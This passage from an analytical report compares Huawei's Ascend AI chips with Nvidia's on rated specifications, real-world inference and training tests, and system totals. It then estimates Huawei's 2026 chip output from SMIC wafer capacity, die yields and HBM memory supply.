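| Memory bandwidth per dollar (GB per second) | 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The 950DT has half the H100's FP8 rate and about a fifth more memory bandwidth. Training needs both, but McGuire argues that bandwidth often matters more than TPP when a model is answering users. For a Chinese company that mainly serves chatbot users, the B300's lead on paper may be closer to twofold than sevenfold.

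Adjusting for price narrows the gap further, but the price evidence is weak. Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the 950DT and assumed $20,000. At that price, the B300 delivers 3.4 times as many FP4 operations per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The first result is fairly safe, since Huawei would have to charge about $5,900 to match the B300. The bandwidth result is more sensitive to the assumed price. At $15,000 the 950DT would deliver a third more bandwidth per dollar than the B300, and at $25,000 it would deliver a fifth less.

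Huawei's lower prices appear to have once made up for more of its performance gap with Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman calculated that the Ascend 910B, at about $16,000, and the H100, at $44,000, both delivered about 22 billion FP16 operations per second per dollar in 2022. Two years later the figures were 29 billion for Huawei's 910C and 64 billion for Nvidia's B200, based partly on estimated prices. The 2022 comparison also overstated the 910B's value for large jobs, because it had half the H100's memory bandwidth and slower links. Prices also reflect scarcity and subsidy, so performance per dollar is a better measure of what a buyer gets than of what a chip costs to make.

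Units cause the most confusion in comparisons of link speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia advertises 1,800 GB per second for Blackwell, counting both directions. Huawei advertises 2,000 for the 950, which Epoch AI thinks is also a two-way figure. If so, the one-way speeds are 900 for Nvidia and 1,000 for Huawei. Comparing one company's one-way figure with the other's two-way figure would make Huawei look about twice as fast as Nvidia, or Nvidia nearly twice as fast as Huawei. Even the one-way figures aren't quite equivalent. Every chip in Nvidia's 72-chip rack can send data to any other at full speed, while Huawei's figure is only the rate at which a chip can send data into a much larger network, where congestion may slow traffic between distant chips.

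### Dating a chip

An analyst can measure the lag in years by finding which of the leader's older chips the follower's new chip matches and taking the older chip's age. This lag grows steadily between the follower's releases, as it does for manufacturing processes. The ratio of the follower's chip to the leader's current best stays constant until the leader releases a better chip, then jumps, as it does when Rubin replaces the B300.

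Epoch AI estimates how far Huawei trails Nvidia by comparing Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's older H100. The 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed and comparable memory bandwidth, and the H100 began shipping in 2022, which puts Huawei about four years behind.

The 950DT has only about half the H100's speed, so the two chips are not a match. On arithmetic performance alone, the 950DT's TPP of 8,000 falls between those of Nvidia's A100 from 2020, at 4,992 (312 × 16), and the H100 from 2022, at 15,832. That puts the lag between four and six years. If Nvidia's performance had grown at a constant percentage rate between the two chips, it would have passed 8,000 about four-tenths of the way through, which puts Huawei a little over five years behind.

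Memory bandwidth gives a shorter lag. The 950DT already exceeds the H100, but Nvidia's B200 had twice the 950DT's bandwidth in 2024, so the lag is between two and four years. The estimate also depends on who counts as the leader. AMD, Nvidia's American rival, released the MI300X in 2023 with 5,300 GB per second, so including all Western designers makes the lag at least three years.

Four years is a compromise between a lag of about five years in arithmetic and about three in memory. It is a reasonable estimate for a chip that does mixed work, and Epoch AI's reading of Huawei's roadmap also gives four years for a chip due in late 2028. The four-year figure understates Huawei's lag for jobs limited by arithmetic and overstates it for jobs limited by memory.

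The same method gives a very different result for the 910C. Its TPP also falls between the A100's and the H100's, but it came out in 2024, so it was two to four years behind at release. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, so Huawei is responsible for only part of the two years it appears to have fallen further behind in two years.

### Where paper comparisons go wrong

Comparing chips on paper can mislead when one of them was hardly ever made. In 2022 the Chinese start-up Biren announced the BR100, which could do 1,024 trillion FP16 operations per second, against 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100. On paper, China had the fastest AI chip in the world. But Biren never made the BR100 in large quantities, because export restrictions cut the company off from TSMC's wafers. Without the BR100, the best Chinese chip of 2022 was the 910B, at 376 trillion, and the H100 was 2.6 times as fast.

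Even careful lists can include a chip too early. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman listed an "Ascend 920" as China's leading chip for that year, although its specifications had not been published. Huawei's best chip of 2025 turned out to be the 910C. Requiring evidence of units sold before including a chip avoids this mistake.

A real chip can also reach buyers in a weaker form than announced. The 950PR is rated at 2,000 trillion operations per second at FP4, with 128 GB of memory, but the Atlas 350, the card on which Huawei sells it, has 1,560 trillion and up to 112 GB. The B300 is 8.7 times as fast as the card at FP4, compared with 6.75 times as fast as the announced chip.

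When Huawei launched the Atlas 350, it claimed the card was 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) reported the claim beside the card's FP4 rate. The H20 is a cut-down H200, and chips of that generation have an FP8 mode but no FP4 mode. FP4 data doesn't speed up their arithmetic, so the two chips can't be compared at FP4.

The ratings can be compared using TPP, which is 6,240 for the card (1,560 × 4). McGuire puts the H200's processing power at over six times the H20's, which implies an H20 TPP between 2,300 and 2,600. The card's TPP is therefore roughly 2.4 to 2.8 times the H20's. Dividing the card's FP4 rate by the H20's FP8 rate would instead give a ratio of about five. Huawei's multiple is slightly above the TPP-based range, and the published ratings don't show how the company calculated it.

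Chips rated at the same number of bits may also use different number formats. The 950DT supports ordinary FP8 and HiF8, according to TrendForce. HiF8 is Huawei's own format, so a developer may have to convert a model before the chip reaches its advertised rate.

The larger problem with Huawei's claim is that it compares the Atlas 350 with the H20, a chip Nvidia slowed down so that it could sell it in China under the export rules. The H20's TPP therefore reflects the limit set by the American government. The Atlas 350 is well ahead of the H20, but the closely related H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, which makes it about 2.5 times as fast as the Atlas 350.

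The H20 was the right comparison for a Chinese buyer who could get nothing better from Nvidia, but it never measured how far Huawei trails Nvidia. It became less relevant to buyers in January 2026, when BIS began to consider licences for the H200.

Comparing a figure for one die with a figure for a whole package gives the wrong ratio. The 910C holds two processor dies, and Huawei's paper on its systems gives a link speed of 196 GB per second for each die. Blackwell's 900 GB per second is for the whole package. Dividing one by the other makes Nvidia look 4.6 times as fast, when its package is only 2.3 times as fast as Huawei's. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, after the number of dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, after the number of packages. Multiplying 144 by the rating of a full package would give twice the rack's actual performance. The TPP definition avoids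 this confusion because it adds up every processing unit on the chip.

Comparisons can also mislead, less visibly, when a manufacturer changes how it calculates peak performance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined Huawei's Ascend 910B, which officially performs 80 trillion more operations per second at FP16 than the first Ascend 910. Half of the gain came from a faster clock and a quarter from an extra calculating unit in each core. The remaining quarter, about 20 trillion, seems to have come from a new method of calculating the peak. Export rules accept the advertised figure, so any such change also affects TPP, and only tests on real work would reveal it.

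### Whether the gap was narrowing

In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese chips were closing the gap on several specifications, but expected China to stay at least one generation behind. The West's lead in FP16 speed had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. The memory bandwidth of Chinese chips had grown by about 24% a year since 2017, compared with 13% for other chips. They thought Chinese chips could match the others' bandwidth as soon as the next generation if the trend held, but warned that export controls on high-bandwidth memory could prevent this.

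Their own table of leading chips gives a less hopeful picture when the comparison starts in 2019:

| Year | Nvidia's chip | Huawei's chip | Nvidia's lead in peak speed | Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | V100 | Ascend 910A | 0.5 times | 0.7 times |
| 2020 | A100 | Ascend 910A | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2022 | H100 | Ascend 910B | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 2024 | B200 | Ascend 910C | 3.0 times | 2.5 times |
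| 2026 | B300 | Ascend 950DT | 6.75 times (FP4) | 2.0 times |

Huawei was ahead in 2019, when TSMC still made its chips, and fell further behind with each Nvidia generation up to 2024. The narrowing since 2018 therefore depends on starting just before the 910A appeared. Memory bandwidth on Nvidia's leading chips rose from 900 to 8,000 GB per second between 2017 and 2024, or about 37% a year, so the 13% growth rate for non-Chinese chips must include many that were well behind the leaders. Huawei's best chips improved by about 20% a year between 2019 and 2024. Trends across all chips can show a country's typical chip catching up while its best one falls behind.

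The chips of 2026 ended the case for convergence in arithmetic speed, but part of the jump in Nvidia's lead from 3.0 to 6.75 times comes from the change of measure. Replacing the B200 with the B300 raises the lead over the 910C only to 3.3 times at FP16. Switching from FP16 to TPP, which counts the B300's FP4 speed, raises it to 4.5, and replacing the 910C with the weaker 950DT raises it to 6.75. Anyone who treats the two years as a trend should hold the precision fixed. If the 950DT's rate halves again at FP16, to 500 trillion operations per second, Nvidia's lead at that precision grew from 3.0 to 5.0 times.

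Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth narrowed from 2.5 times to 2.0 times in 2026, but only over the 950DT. The 950PR, which Huawei planned to ship in larger numbers, has half the bandwidth of its predecessor, the 910C. Rubin, at 22,000 GB per second, will widen the lead over the 950DT to 5.5 times. Huawei caught up in link speed, going from less than half of Blackwell's one-way rate with the 910C to slightly above it with the 950. Rubin doubles Nvidia's rate to 1,800 GB per second, so Huawei's lead will last only until Rubin racks sell in volume.

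## Testing chips and systems on real work

A chip's peak rate is the speed it would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time. No chip reaches that speed when running a real AI model. The shortfall differs between manufacturers, so the gap between two chips on real work can be wider or narrower than the gap between their peak rates.

### Why chips fall short of their ratings

When a model answers users, the chip's arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Operators reduce this waste by serving many users in a batch, so that they share each read of the model's weights.

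Chips also spend time waiting for data from each other. Large models are spread over many chips, and many recent ones are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks (the experts) but use only a few for each token (a word or piece of a word). The chips must send each token to the right experts and collect the results. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a test on 144 Ascend 910C chips in which this traffic took about 36% of the time needed for each token.

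Software determines how much of this traffic happens during calculation, and whether each step of the model runs on a fast routine or a slow general one. Faults stop the work. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), a Chinese trade report, says that Meta's cluster of about 16,000 chips broke down 419 times in 54 days while training Llama 3.1, or nearly eight times a day.

Utilisation measures the combined loss as the number of useful operations the chips performed, divided by the number they could have performed at their peak rate in the same time. Suppose 1,000 chips, each rated at 1,000 trillion operations per second, train a model for a day. At their peak rate they would perform 8.64 × 10²² operations. If they performed 2.6 × 10²² useful operations, utilisation was 30%. The chips may have run at 30% all day, or at 40% with a quarter of the day lost to faults. Engineers often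 leave lost time out of the figure, so two clusters with the same published utilisation can finish the same job weeks apart.

To estimate how much faster one chip is than another on real work, multiply the ratio of their rated speeds by the ratio of their utilisations, meaning the share of its rated speed that each chip reaches. If Nvidia's chip is rated five times as fast as Huawei's and reaches 50% utilisation while Huawei's reaches 30%, Nvidia's is 8.3 times as fast in practice.

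### What a fair test holds fixed

Software alone can change a result by more than a new generation of chips does. Epoch AI cites a test in which SemiAnalysis ran one of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks with two inference programs, which schedule users' requests and run the model. At about 35 tokens per second for each user, the rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with vLLM and 9,228 with SGLang, or 4.8 times as many. An analyst who compared a Huawei system with the vLLM result would find a gap almost five times smaller than one who used the SGLang result.

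A test result needs a date and a software version because software updates can change a chip's speed. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, note that hardware improves in yearly steps but software improves every day. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked how fast chips ran the DeepSeek V4 Pro model after its release in April 2026. Within about six weeks, Nvidia's B200 went from 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt to nearly 500,000 on the same hardware. AMD's MI355X became more than 100 times faster in about a month, mostly because engineers replaced slow fallback routines with proper ones.

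The response speed promised to each user matters just as much. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on Huawei's own system in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. When each user got about 20 tokens per second, each chip produced 1,943 tokens per second. When each user got about 67, the chip could serve only 8 requests at once instead of 96, and its output fell to 538. With shorter prompts at the slower speed, output rose to 2,733, so results for the same chip running the same model differed fivefold.

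Testers must also check the answers. For more than a week after V4 Pro came out, Nvidia's own inference program, TensorRT-LLM, ran the model without crashing but produced invalid text, because engineers had removed an error check instead of fixing the cause. A speed test would have missed this. Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits can also make its answers worse, so Zuo and colleagues compared their 8-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks and found similar scores.

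SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* describes a well-specified test. It states the model (DeepSeek V4 Pro), the precision (FP4), the prompt length (8,192 tokens), the answer length (1,024 tokens), the program (vLLM) and the date (22 May 2026). It also states that vLLM ran without speculative decoding, which speeds up answers by guessing several tokens ahead.

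Even then, the tester must decide whether both sides should run the same program or the best one available to each. Using the same program isolates the hardware better, but it favours the chip the program was written for. Using the best program for each side shows what a buyer would get, but it favours the company with more engineers. It can also reward software built only for the benchmark, which SemiAnalysis complains that companies often submit. SemiAnalysis's own public benchmark, InferenceX, instead reruns its tests continuously.

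### Tests of Huawei's chips

Analysts most often quote the claim that Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches 60% of the speed of Nvidia's H100 when answering users. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* attributes the figure to researchers at DeepSeek. Huawei engineers have published two tests of their own. Outside evidence comes from Yu's university field study, *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026); from Shan and colleagues; and from Cunningham's engineering model in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026).

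| Source | Who ran the test | Ascend hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | DeepSeek | 910C, number unclear | 60% of an H100 |
| Zuo and colleagues | Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI company | 256 chips (910C) | 1,943 tokens per second per chip |
| *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* | Huawei | 144 chips, then 384 (910C) | 2,400 tokens per second per chip |
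| Yu | A university researcher | One server with 16 devices (Ascend 910) | Both models ran correctly after 12 repairs to the software |
| Shan and colleagues | Huawei, with analysis by SemiAnalysis | 950DT, a run split 16 ways | Worked on the day of V4's release |
| Cunningham | Nobody (a calculation) | 950DT | A GB300 chip is 2.9 to 3.3 times as fast at answering users |

Much of the gap behind the 60% figure comes from the 910C's lower peak speed, which on paper is 76% of the H100's at FP16. A result of 60% therefore means that the 910C's utilisation was about four-fifths of the H100's. Blablová and Rahman take 60% of the H100's peak, get 593 trillion operations per second, and conclude that the 910C reached about 80% of its own peak. But they also report that the H100 managed only 700 to 750 trillion of its 989 trillion in SemiAnalysis's tests. Taking 60% of that gives 420 to 450 trillion,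 or under 60% of the 910C's peak. Neither conversion is reliable, because the 700 to 750 trillion was measured by multiplying large matrices, which is much easier to do at full speed than answering users. Blablová and Rahman also don't give the model, batch size or software version behind the 60%.

Huawei's own test suggests a smaller loss. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens per second on the 910C, 89% of a published 2,172 for the H100. That is higher than the ratio of the chips' specifications and would mean the 910C had higher utilisation than the H100. But they did not run the H100 themselves. The published H100 test used larger batches and responded slightly more slowly, and both results assume that 70% of the tokens guessed in advance were correct. The paper's headline speed for reading prompts, 6,688 tokens per second, is a projection that assumes perfectly balanced work. The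 measured speed was 5,655, or 90% of the H100's.

The two figures are compatible if the 60% came from less heavily tuned software. Huawei and SiliconFlow rewrote core routines for one model on one system, so their result is closer to a ceiling than to what an ordinary customer would get. Two months later, Huawei reported a higher output of 2,400 tokens per second in a second paper. Some of the increase may come from better software, but the engineers also served 120 requests per chip instead of 96.

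Yu's study is at the other end of the range. Yu ran two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller relative of V4 Pro, and had to patch Huawei's inference software 12 times before both worked. Yu also had to leave off several features that speed up the work because they gave wrong results or crashed. Under load, the chips failed intermittently with errors that Yu could not trace, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests and collapsed with more. Yu deliberately chose difficult models and made no comparison with Nvidia, so the study can't be used to calculate a Huawei-to-Nvidia performance ratio. The chip count is also uncertain because the 16 devices had 64 GB of memory each, which fits either 16 Ascend 910Bs or eight 910Cs, each with two 64 GB dies.

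Yet Shan and colleagues found that Huawei had fast, working software for V4 on the day the model came out. Nvidia was the only other company that did, and for DeepSeek's previous major models, only Nvidia's software had worked on the first day. Part of DeepSeek's official service has run on Huawei chips since V4's release. Huawei's engineers can evidently prepare a chosen model very well, but a customer who departs from the tested set-up, as Yu did, still runs into trouble. Far more combinations of features work without help on Nvidia's chips.

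Independent comparisons on equal terms are still scarce. In June 2026 Shan and colleagues had speed measurements for Huawei but left a comparison with Nvidia's H200 and B200 to a later article. Neither Blablová and Rahman nor Cunningham cites a result for a Chinese chip from MLPerf, the best-known industry benchmark, where manufacturers submit their own results. Outsiders have also had little time to test the newest chips. Huawei planned to start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). ServerNews reported in *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) that the first cluster built on the 950DT began operating only in November.

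### Whole systems

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. The totals below multiply each chip's rating by the number of chips, and assume that the Atlas 950, Huawei's newest system, uses only 950DT chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 at full size | Nvidia GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 8,192 | 72 |
| TPP (millions) | 4.6 | 65.5 | 3.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 1,230 | 32,800 | 576 |
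| Link speed, one way, all chips (TB per second) | 154 | 8,200 | 65 |
| Rated power of the chips alone (kW) | 269 | – | 86 |

Huawei's CloudMatrix beats an Nvidia rack in every performance total. According to a forum summary of one of its articles, SemiAnalysis judged the Huawei system arguably a generation ahead of what Nvidia and AMD were selling, even though its chips were a generation behind. At FP16 the CloudMatrix has 1.6 times the rack's computing speed, but its chips draw 3.1 times as much electricity, so each operation uses about twice as much energy. Including networking and cooling doesn't change this ratio much, because it roughly doubles the power needed for both companies' chips. Cunningham puts 42 CloudMatrix systems at about 23 megawatts, or 550 kilowatts each, roughly double the chips' rating. Shan and colleagues allow 2.17 kilowatts for each Nvidia B200, also about double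 its rating. For Huawei's newer 950DT, Cunningham estimates that the energy per token is about the same as the GB300's.

The Atlas 950's total equals that of about 17 GB300 racks, or six to seven racks of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. The total alone is not very informative, because a buyer can install that many Nvidia racks side by side. Huawei offers a fast network across all 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's fastest links connect only chips in the same rack. Between racks, a GB300 chip's communication speed drops from 900 GB per second to 100.

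A large group of linked chips does help with some work. Shan and colleagues found that GB300 racks beat every other system they tested on V4 Pro, largely because they can spread the model's experts across 72 linked chips without using slow connections. Linking thousands of chips could extend that advantage. Messages between experts are tiny (Huawei says 96% are two bytes long), so the narrower links on Huawei's chips may matter less for this work.

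Some links in the Atlas 950 are better than others. The CloudMatrix 384, like an Nvidia rack, lets all its chips send data at full speed at once. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't do this across thousands of chips, so the Atlas 950 joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight such groups in the full system. Its speed on a given model therefore depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips.

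To judge this, an outsider would need to know the bisection bandwidth (the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other) and the speed between any given pair of chips. Huawei publishes neither. The machine it displayed at a Shanghai conference in mid-2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full size, and about as much rated computing power as two GB300 racks. Its advertised 256 TB of memory probably includes the memory of the ordinary processors, since 1,024 950DTs would carry only about 147 TB.

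Large systems also have more parts that can fail or waste power. Huawei says that new optical units in a planned system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips will replace 40,000 conventional ones and save more than 550 kilowatts, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). That is about as much power as an entire CloudMatrix draws. Huawei also said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, which is good evidence that the systems work but doesn't show how fast they are.

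### Training runs and developers' choices

Training is a harder test than answering users, because thousands of chips must exchange results continuously for weeks. Huawei reported about 30% utilisation in a tuned run that trained its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. Cunningham calculates from this figure that a GB300 chip trains eight to ten times as fast as a 910C or 950DT. On paper, the GB300 is about five times as fast as the 950DT at equal precision, so the estimate implies that Nvidia's chips reach 48% to 60% utilisation.

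The largest known run on Chinese chips is that of Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which said it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them and never had to return to an earlier saved state. Meituan did not name the chip but said each had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800, which rules out the 910C and suggests the 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimates that the run needed 10²⁵ operations and 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on the whole cluster. At the 910B's peak rate, those chip-days would have supplied 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so overall utilisation would be about 18%. This figure rests on Cunningham's assumptions of 30% utilisation, taken from Pangu, and further losses to faults. Meituan has not published the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate.

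LongCat shows that Chinese chips can complete a very large training run, but the model scores below the leading ones on benchmarks. In June 2026, Shen wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that no top Chinese model was known to have gone through pre-training, the first and most demanding stage, on domestic chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but Reuters did not say which stage.

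Chinese developers have also strongly preferred Western chips for training. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western chips. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips to answer users and keep Nvidia's for training.

Weak hardware is only one explanation for the slow adoption of Huawei's AI chips. Nvidia released CUDA, the software on which most AI programs run, about 12 years before Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN. Developers often call CANN unstable and poorly documented, and moving a program to it takes work even when the chip is good enough. Huawei's Ascend 950 supports the style of programming that CUDA uses, so if developers' habit of using CUDA is the main obstacle, adoption should speed up with this generation.

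Supply could also explain much of the pattern. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 910Bs in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, so many developers may have used Nvidia because they couldn't get enough of anything else. Beijing also urges companies to buy domestic chips, while American rules make it legally risky to use Huawei's. Beijing's pressure makes an announcement of a model trained on domestic chips weaker evidence of the chips' quality, and continued demand for Nvidia stronger evidence of a real gap.

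How much Chinese companies use Huawei's chips for training compared with answering users is more informative than their overall preference. Habit and legal risk should discourage both uses, yet the companies use the chips widely for answering users. A real weakness in training would produce this difference, but so would a shortage, since training needs thousands of identical chips in one place. The R2 attempt is harder to explain by supply or habit, because DeepSeek had the chips and help from Huawei's engineers. But the attempt came before the Ascend 950 went on sale. If a leading developer chose the 950 to pre-train its main model while it could still get enough Nvidia chips, that would be much better evidence that the training gap had closed.

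## Counting how many chips a country can make

Tests on real work show how fast a chip is, but the computing power a country adds in a year also depends on how many chips it makes. Huawei doesn't publish that number, so analysts estimate it from the factory upwards. The calculation takes two lines:

good dies = wafers × share given to AI chips × dies per wafer × die yield

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

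The scarcest input limits how many chips can be made. A company with dies for three million chips but memory for only half a million can build half a million. Chips are also finished some months after work on their wafers starts, and this delay makes a large difference to the count when production is growing quickly.

### Wafers and the share for AI chips

Huawei's AI chips need SMIC's most advanced lines, at 7 nm and below. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimates that these lines could process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this conservative. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, which would be faster growth. The two reports may not cover the same factories. The Financial Times also described a plant dedicated to Huawei's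 AI chips, with two more to follow, while Patel and colleagues treat Huawei's own plants as an addition to SMIC's capacity.

The share of wafers that goes to AI chips is harder to estimate because SMIC can change it quickly. The same lines make Huawei's phone processors, and Patel and colleagues explain that Ascend dies got a fairly low share in 2025 because small phone dies were better business. Other designers want the wafers too. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than its ability to design chips. The government can also intervene. A December 2025 letter from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first.

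### Dies per wafer and yield

A wafer is round and dies are rectangular, so the dies at the edge come out incomplete. The usual approximation for a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A is:

dies per wafer = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2A)

The number of whole dies on a wafer is roughly the wafer's area divided by the die's, minus the incomplete dies at the edge. A 300 mm wafer therefore holds 88 − 24 = 64 whole dies of 800 mm², or 516 − 57 = 459 phone dies of 137 mm². Large dies waste a larger share of the wafer, even before counting defective ones.

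The simplest yield formula treats defects as specks that land on the wafer at random, any one of which ruins the die it hits. If the wafer has D defects per mm² on average, the chance that a die of area A has none is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

For Epoch AI's 137 mm² phone die with a 70% yield, solving 0.70 = exp(−137 × D) gives D = 0.0026 per mm², or about 0.26 per cm². An 800 mm² die would then have 2.08 defects on average, and exp(−2.08) is about 12%. The 70% is an illustration, not a measurement of SMIC's process. At that defect density, Huawei's dies would fare as follows, with an 800 mm² die for comparison:

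| | Phone die | Ascend 950 die | Ascend 910C die | Very large die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (mm²) | 137 | 400 | 665 | 800 |
| Whole dies per wafer | 459 | 143 | 80 | 64 |
| Yield | 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| Good dies per wafer | 321 | 50 | 14 | 8 |

The simple formula underestimates the yield of large dies because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any. A common formula for clustered defects is Y = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 3 and the phone die's yield still at 70%, the 800 mm² die yields about 19%.

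Huawei's switch from the Ascend 910C to the Ascend 950 lowers the TPP of its best chip by a third, from 12,064 to 8,000, but at these yields it raises the total TPP from each wafer. Both chips use two dies. At the illustrative defect rate, a wafer of 910C dies makes about seven chips with a combined TPP of roughly 85,000. A wafer of 950 dies makes about 25 chips with a combined TPP of roughly 200,000, or 2.4 times as much. A company short of wafers can therefore raise its total TPP by designing a weaker chip. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes the same strategy of using smaller dies and advanced packaging to achieve reasonable yields and large volumes.

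The size of the 950's advantage depends on the defect rate. If every die worked, a wafer of 950s would still deliver about 1.2 times as much performance as a wafer of 910Cs, because the 950 has slightly more performance per square millimetre and wastes less of the wafer's edge. If 40% of 910C dies worked, the advantage would be 1.7 times. The comparison also uses the same defect density for both chips, although the 950 is made on SMIC's N+3 process, which probably produces more defects than the older process because it takes more steps. The 950's advantage would disappear if N+3 had about 1.8 times the defect density of the older process.

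The same arithmetic can catch errors in published estimates. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. At 80 dies of the 910C's size per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, even if every one works. A 40% yield would give 640,000 good dies a month, or 7.7 million a year. Epoch AI's illustrative yield would give about 280,000 a month, or 3.4 million a year. Patel and colleagues therefore probably meant millions a year.

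### Memory, packaging and delay

The 910C carries 128 GB of HBM in eight stacks of 16 GB. No Chinese company made HBM in quantity in 2024. The United States announced controls on it on 2 December 2024, and suppliers had until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks in all, seven million of them in December alone. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million.

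Each 910C uses eight memory stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. Some packages fail during assembly, and a failed package usually wastes the good parts inside it. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80%, which would leave about 1.3 million working chips.

Domestic supply is far smaller. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about two million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so two million would supply 250,000 chips, and 300,000 chips would need 2.4 million. Neither end of the range seems to include packaging losses.

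The number of chips that a given supply of memory supports also depends on the chip's design. Epoch AI believes that the version of the Ascend 950DT shipping in 2026 has four 24 GB stacks of HBM, so two million stacks would be enough for 500,000 chips. Suppose SMIC gives 10,000 wafers a month to 950 dies and gets 50 good dies per wafer. It would make six million dies a year, enough for three million chips. Huawei could still assemble only 500,000 chips with that memory, and about 400,000 of them would work. Doubling the wafers or the die yield would not increase output, and an analyst who counted only dies would overstate it about sixfold.

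Patel and colleagues argue that HBM was the scarcest input. They point out that in trade talks China asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for access to TSMC or to lithography machines. Such requests are useful evidence of what a country's industry lacks, though negotiators may also ask for what they think they can get. Liang and Li see SMIC's capacity as the pressing limit. Both views can be right, because Huawei gets priority at SMIC and can run short of memory first, while smaller designers may not get enough wafers. Chips such as Huawei's 950PR use ordinary memory instead of HBM, so wafers could limit them sooner. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up.

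The delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip has a large effect on estimates of output from new capacity. Epoch AI assumes five months. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT's wafer starts for HBM would rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. With a five-month delay, chips finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If wafer starts rose steadily, CXMT would start at most about 110,000 wafers in those months, whereas multiplying the year-end rate by 12 gives 360,000. In Epoch AI's model, treating the capacity figures as year-end rates and adding the delay reduced Huawei's estimated 2026 output from domestic HBM by three quarters.

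### Huawei's output in 2026, by source of memory

Because memory is the scarcest input, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory similar to a phone's, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | Press report of Huawei's plan |
| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | Estimated stockpile minus estimated use |
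| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | Model of Chinese HBM production |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | Distributors' revenue |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | |

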